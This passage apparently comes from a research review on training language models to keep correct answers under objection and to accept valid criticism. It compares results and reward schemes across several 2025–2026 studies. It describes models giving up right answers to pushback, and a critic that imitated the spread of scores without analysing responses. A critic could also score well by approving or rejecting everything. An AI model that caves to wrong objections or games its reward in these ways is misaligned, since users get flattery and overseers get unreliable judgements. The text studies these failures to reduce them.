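Training may have made the models only more reluctant to change their answers, or also better at telling good objections from bad. One way to separate the two effects is to compare the odds that a model sticks to its answer when it is right with the odds that it does so when it is wrong. For Qwen3-8B before and after training, the ratios are

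$$\frac{0.533/0.467}{0.159/0.841} \approx 6.0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0.889/0.111}{0.467/0.533} \approx 9.1$$

A model that ignored objections would score 1, since it would stick to right and wrong answers equally often. For Gemma-2 9B the ratio rose from 4.6 to 10.6. Both models stuck to their answers more often, and by this measure they also became better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

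Each of these ratios comes from a model defending its own first answers, and the trained models gave different answers and made different mistakes from the original models. Abbasloo and Cheng therefore gave every model the original model's first answers and identical objections. In this test, Qwen3-8B's ratio rose from about 6 to about 12 with training. The average of how often the model kept right answers and how often it accepted right criticism rose from 68.7% to 73.8% for Qwen3-8B and from 59.0% to 76.2% for Gemma. So much of the large change in Qwen3-8B's headline figures comes from making fewer errors of one kind and more of the other, while its judgement improved by about five points.

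Another test of the same kind used objections from Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 on the nine benchmarks. The training raised Qwen3-8B's final accuracy from 52.3% to 66.4% against Gemini and from 49.4% to 55.5% against Claude. No other training method raised either base model's final accuracy by more than 1.4 points.

The most convincing test raised the probability of the original model's first answer when it wrote its final one, so that it switched answers at the same rate as the trained model. The original Gemma still scored 7.5 points below the trained version against Gemini's objections and 4.4 points below it against Claude's. For Qwen3-8B the gaps were 12.4 and 8.3 points, although the increases in probability that the researchers had fixed in advance were too small and they had to add larger ones later. The trained models were evidently better at choosing which answers to keep.

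Telling the original model to be stubborn had little effect. Even when told to change its answer only if the objection proved it wrong beyond doubt, Qwen3-8B kept 59.5% of its right answers, up from 53.4%.

Other parts of the training mostly shifted the balance between keeping right answers and accepting right criticism. One version had to rule on the criticism but earned no reward for ruling correctly. It kept right answers 6.2 percentage points less often and accepted right criticism 7.6 points more often, so the average of the two rates was about the same. Quadrupling the penalty for refusing a correct objection had a similar effect. A developer who expects well-informed critics could therefore train a more receptive model without much loss of judgement.

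Abbasloo and Cheng also tested a released Llama model from an earlier project, which its developers had trained to resist bad persuasion and accept good persuasion. It kept its right answers 15.1 points more often than the model it started from, but accepted correct criticism 14.7 points less often. The average of the two rates hardly changed, as would happen if training had only made the model more stubborn. The two projects used different training data, so this doesn't prove that one method is better.

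All of these findings come from one recent preprint, and nobody else appears to have replicated them. The main results are for models with 8 and 9 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Four other models also improved, but the largest, Qwen3-14B, had little room for improvement because it initially gave up a right answer in only 1.8% of cases. Every reward relied on an exact match with a known answer, so it is unclear whether the method could teach a model to judge criticism of an essay or a policy recommendation.

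### What other trained critics are rewarded for

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ReCrit*, also reward how an answer changes. They point out that a final-answer reward can increase both repairs and capitulations, which cancel out in the score. Their method gives each of the four outcomes its own reward. The table compares these rewards with the reward for the final answer alone and with SCoRe's reward for the second attempt, using $\alpha = 10$.

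| Outcome | Final answer only | SCoRe | ReCrit |
|---|---|---|---|
| right answer kept | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| right answer lost | 0 | −10 | −1 |
| wrong answer kept | 0 | 0 | −0.1 |
| wrong answer repaired | 1 | 11 | 1 |

In ReCrit, the reward for keeping a right answer is 1.6 points higher than for losing it, and the reward for repairing a wrong answer is 1.1 points higher than for keeping it, so the reward favours keeping an answer over changing it. The feedback in training is randomly hostile, neutral or supportive and contains no information about the answer, so the model can't use its tone to decide what to do.

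With ReCrit, accuracy after feedback on three sets of science questions rose from 38.2% to 51.5% for a model with 4 billion parameters and from 45.4% to 55.6% for one with 9 billion. Some of the gain may come from an extra step at the end of each exchange, in which another trained model reads the candidate answers, reasons briefly and picks the final option. The feedback also never includes an argument for a particular answer, so ReCrit, like SCoRe, doesn't train a model to evaluate such arguments.

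Other projects train the critic instead of the model that responds to it. *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (2026) uses a small model to detect answers that misquote a value from a table. The critic first learns to imitate the verdicts of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then earns rewards when its own verdicts match verified labels. It gets no reward if it misses a real error or reports a false one. Because the reward depends only on the verdict, such a critic could still give a bad reason for a correct verdict. The meta-verifier in DeepSeekMath-V2 was meant to prevent this.

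*One Model to Critique Them All* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2025) describes ToolRM, a family of critics that judge how models use software tools. Each critic reads two responses to the same request and earns a point for choosing the better one. A program ranks the responses by comparing their tool calls with a reference. If a hotel booking needs four details and a response gets three right, that call scores 0.75.

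An earlier version of the critic scored one response at a time and learned to imitate the spread of scores in the training data without analysing the responses. Comparing pairs reduces this problem and also prevents a critic from doing well by approving or objecting to everything. The trained critics were up to 14.28% more accurate at choosing between responses, and Li and colleagues report that they also helped with self-correction. However, choosing the better of two responses doesn't establish whether either is right, which a model needs to know when deciding whether to keep its only answer.

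Training can also reward a critic when another model uses its criticism to improve an answer. *Critique-RL* (2025) found that this reward alone doesn't produce a good critic. One likely reason is that a revision can succeed after a poor critique or fail after a good one. *RefCritic* (2025) therefore rewards both a correct judgement of the original answer and advice that leads to a better revision. *ProCrit* (2026) does much the same for a critic that helps detect sarcasm in posts with pictures, and gives no credit for feedback that produces no visible improvement.

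These methods all depend on known answers or reliable labels. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) tested training without them. A model solved logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, judged its own solutions, and learned to prefer those it had approved. Gemma 3 4B improved from 31.0% to 40.7%, and to 44.8% when it worked through easier puzzles first. With verdicts based on the true answers, it reached 53.3%.

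Model size made a large difference. A version with 1 billion parameters improved only from 7.8% to 8.4%, while one with 12 billion reached 52.8% after several rounds of feedback and revision, close to the 53.6% it reached with the true answers. Qi and colleagues measured how well the models solved puzzles, but didn't test whether they had become better at keeping a right answer when someone objected to it.
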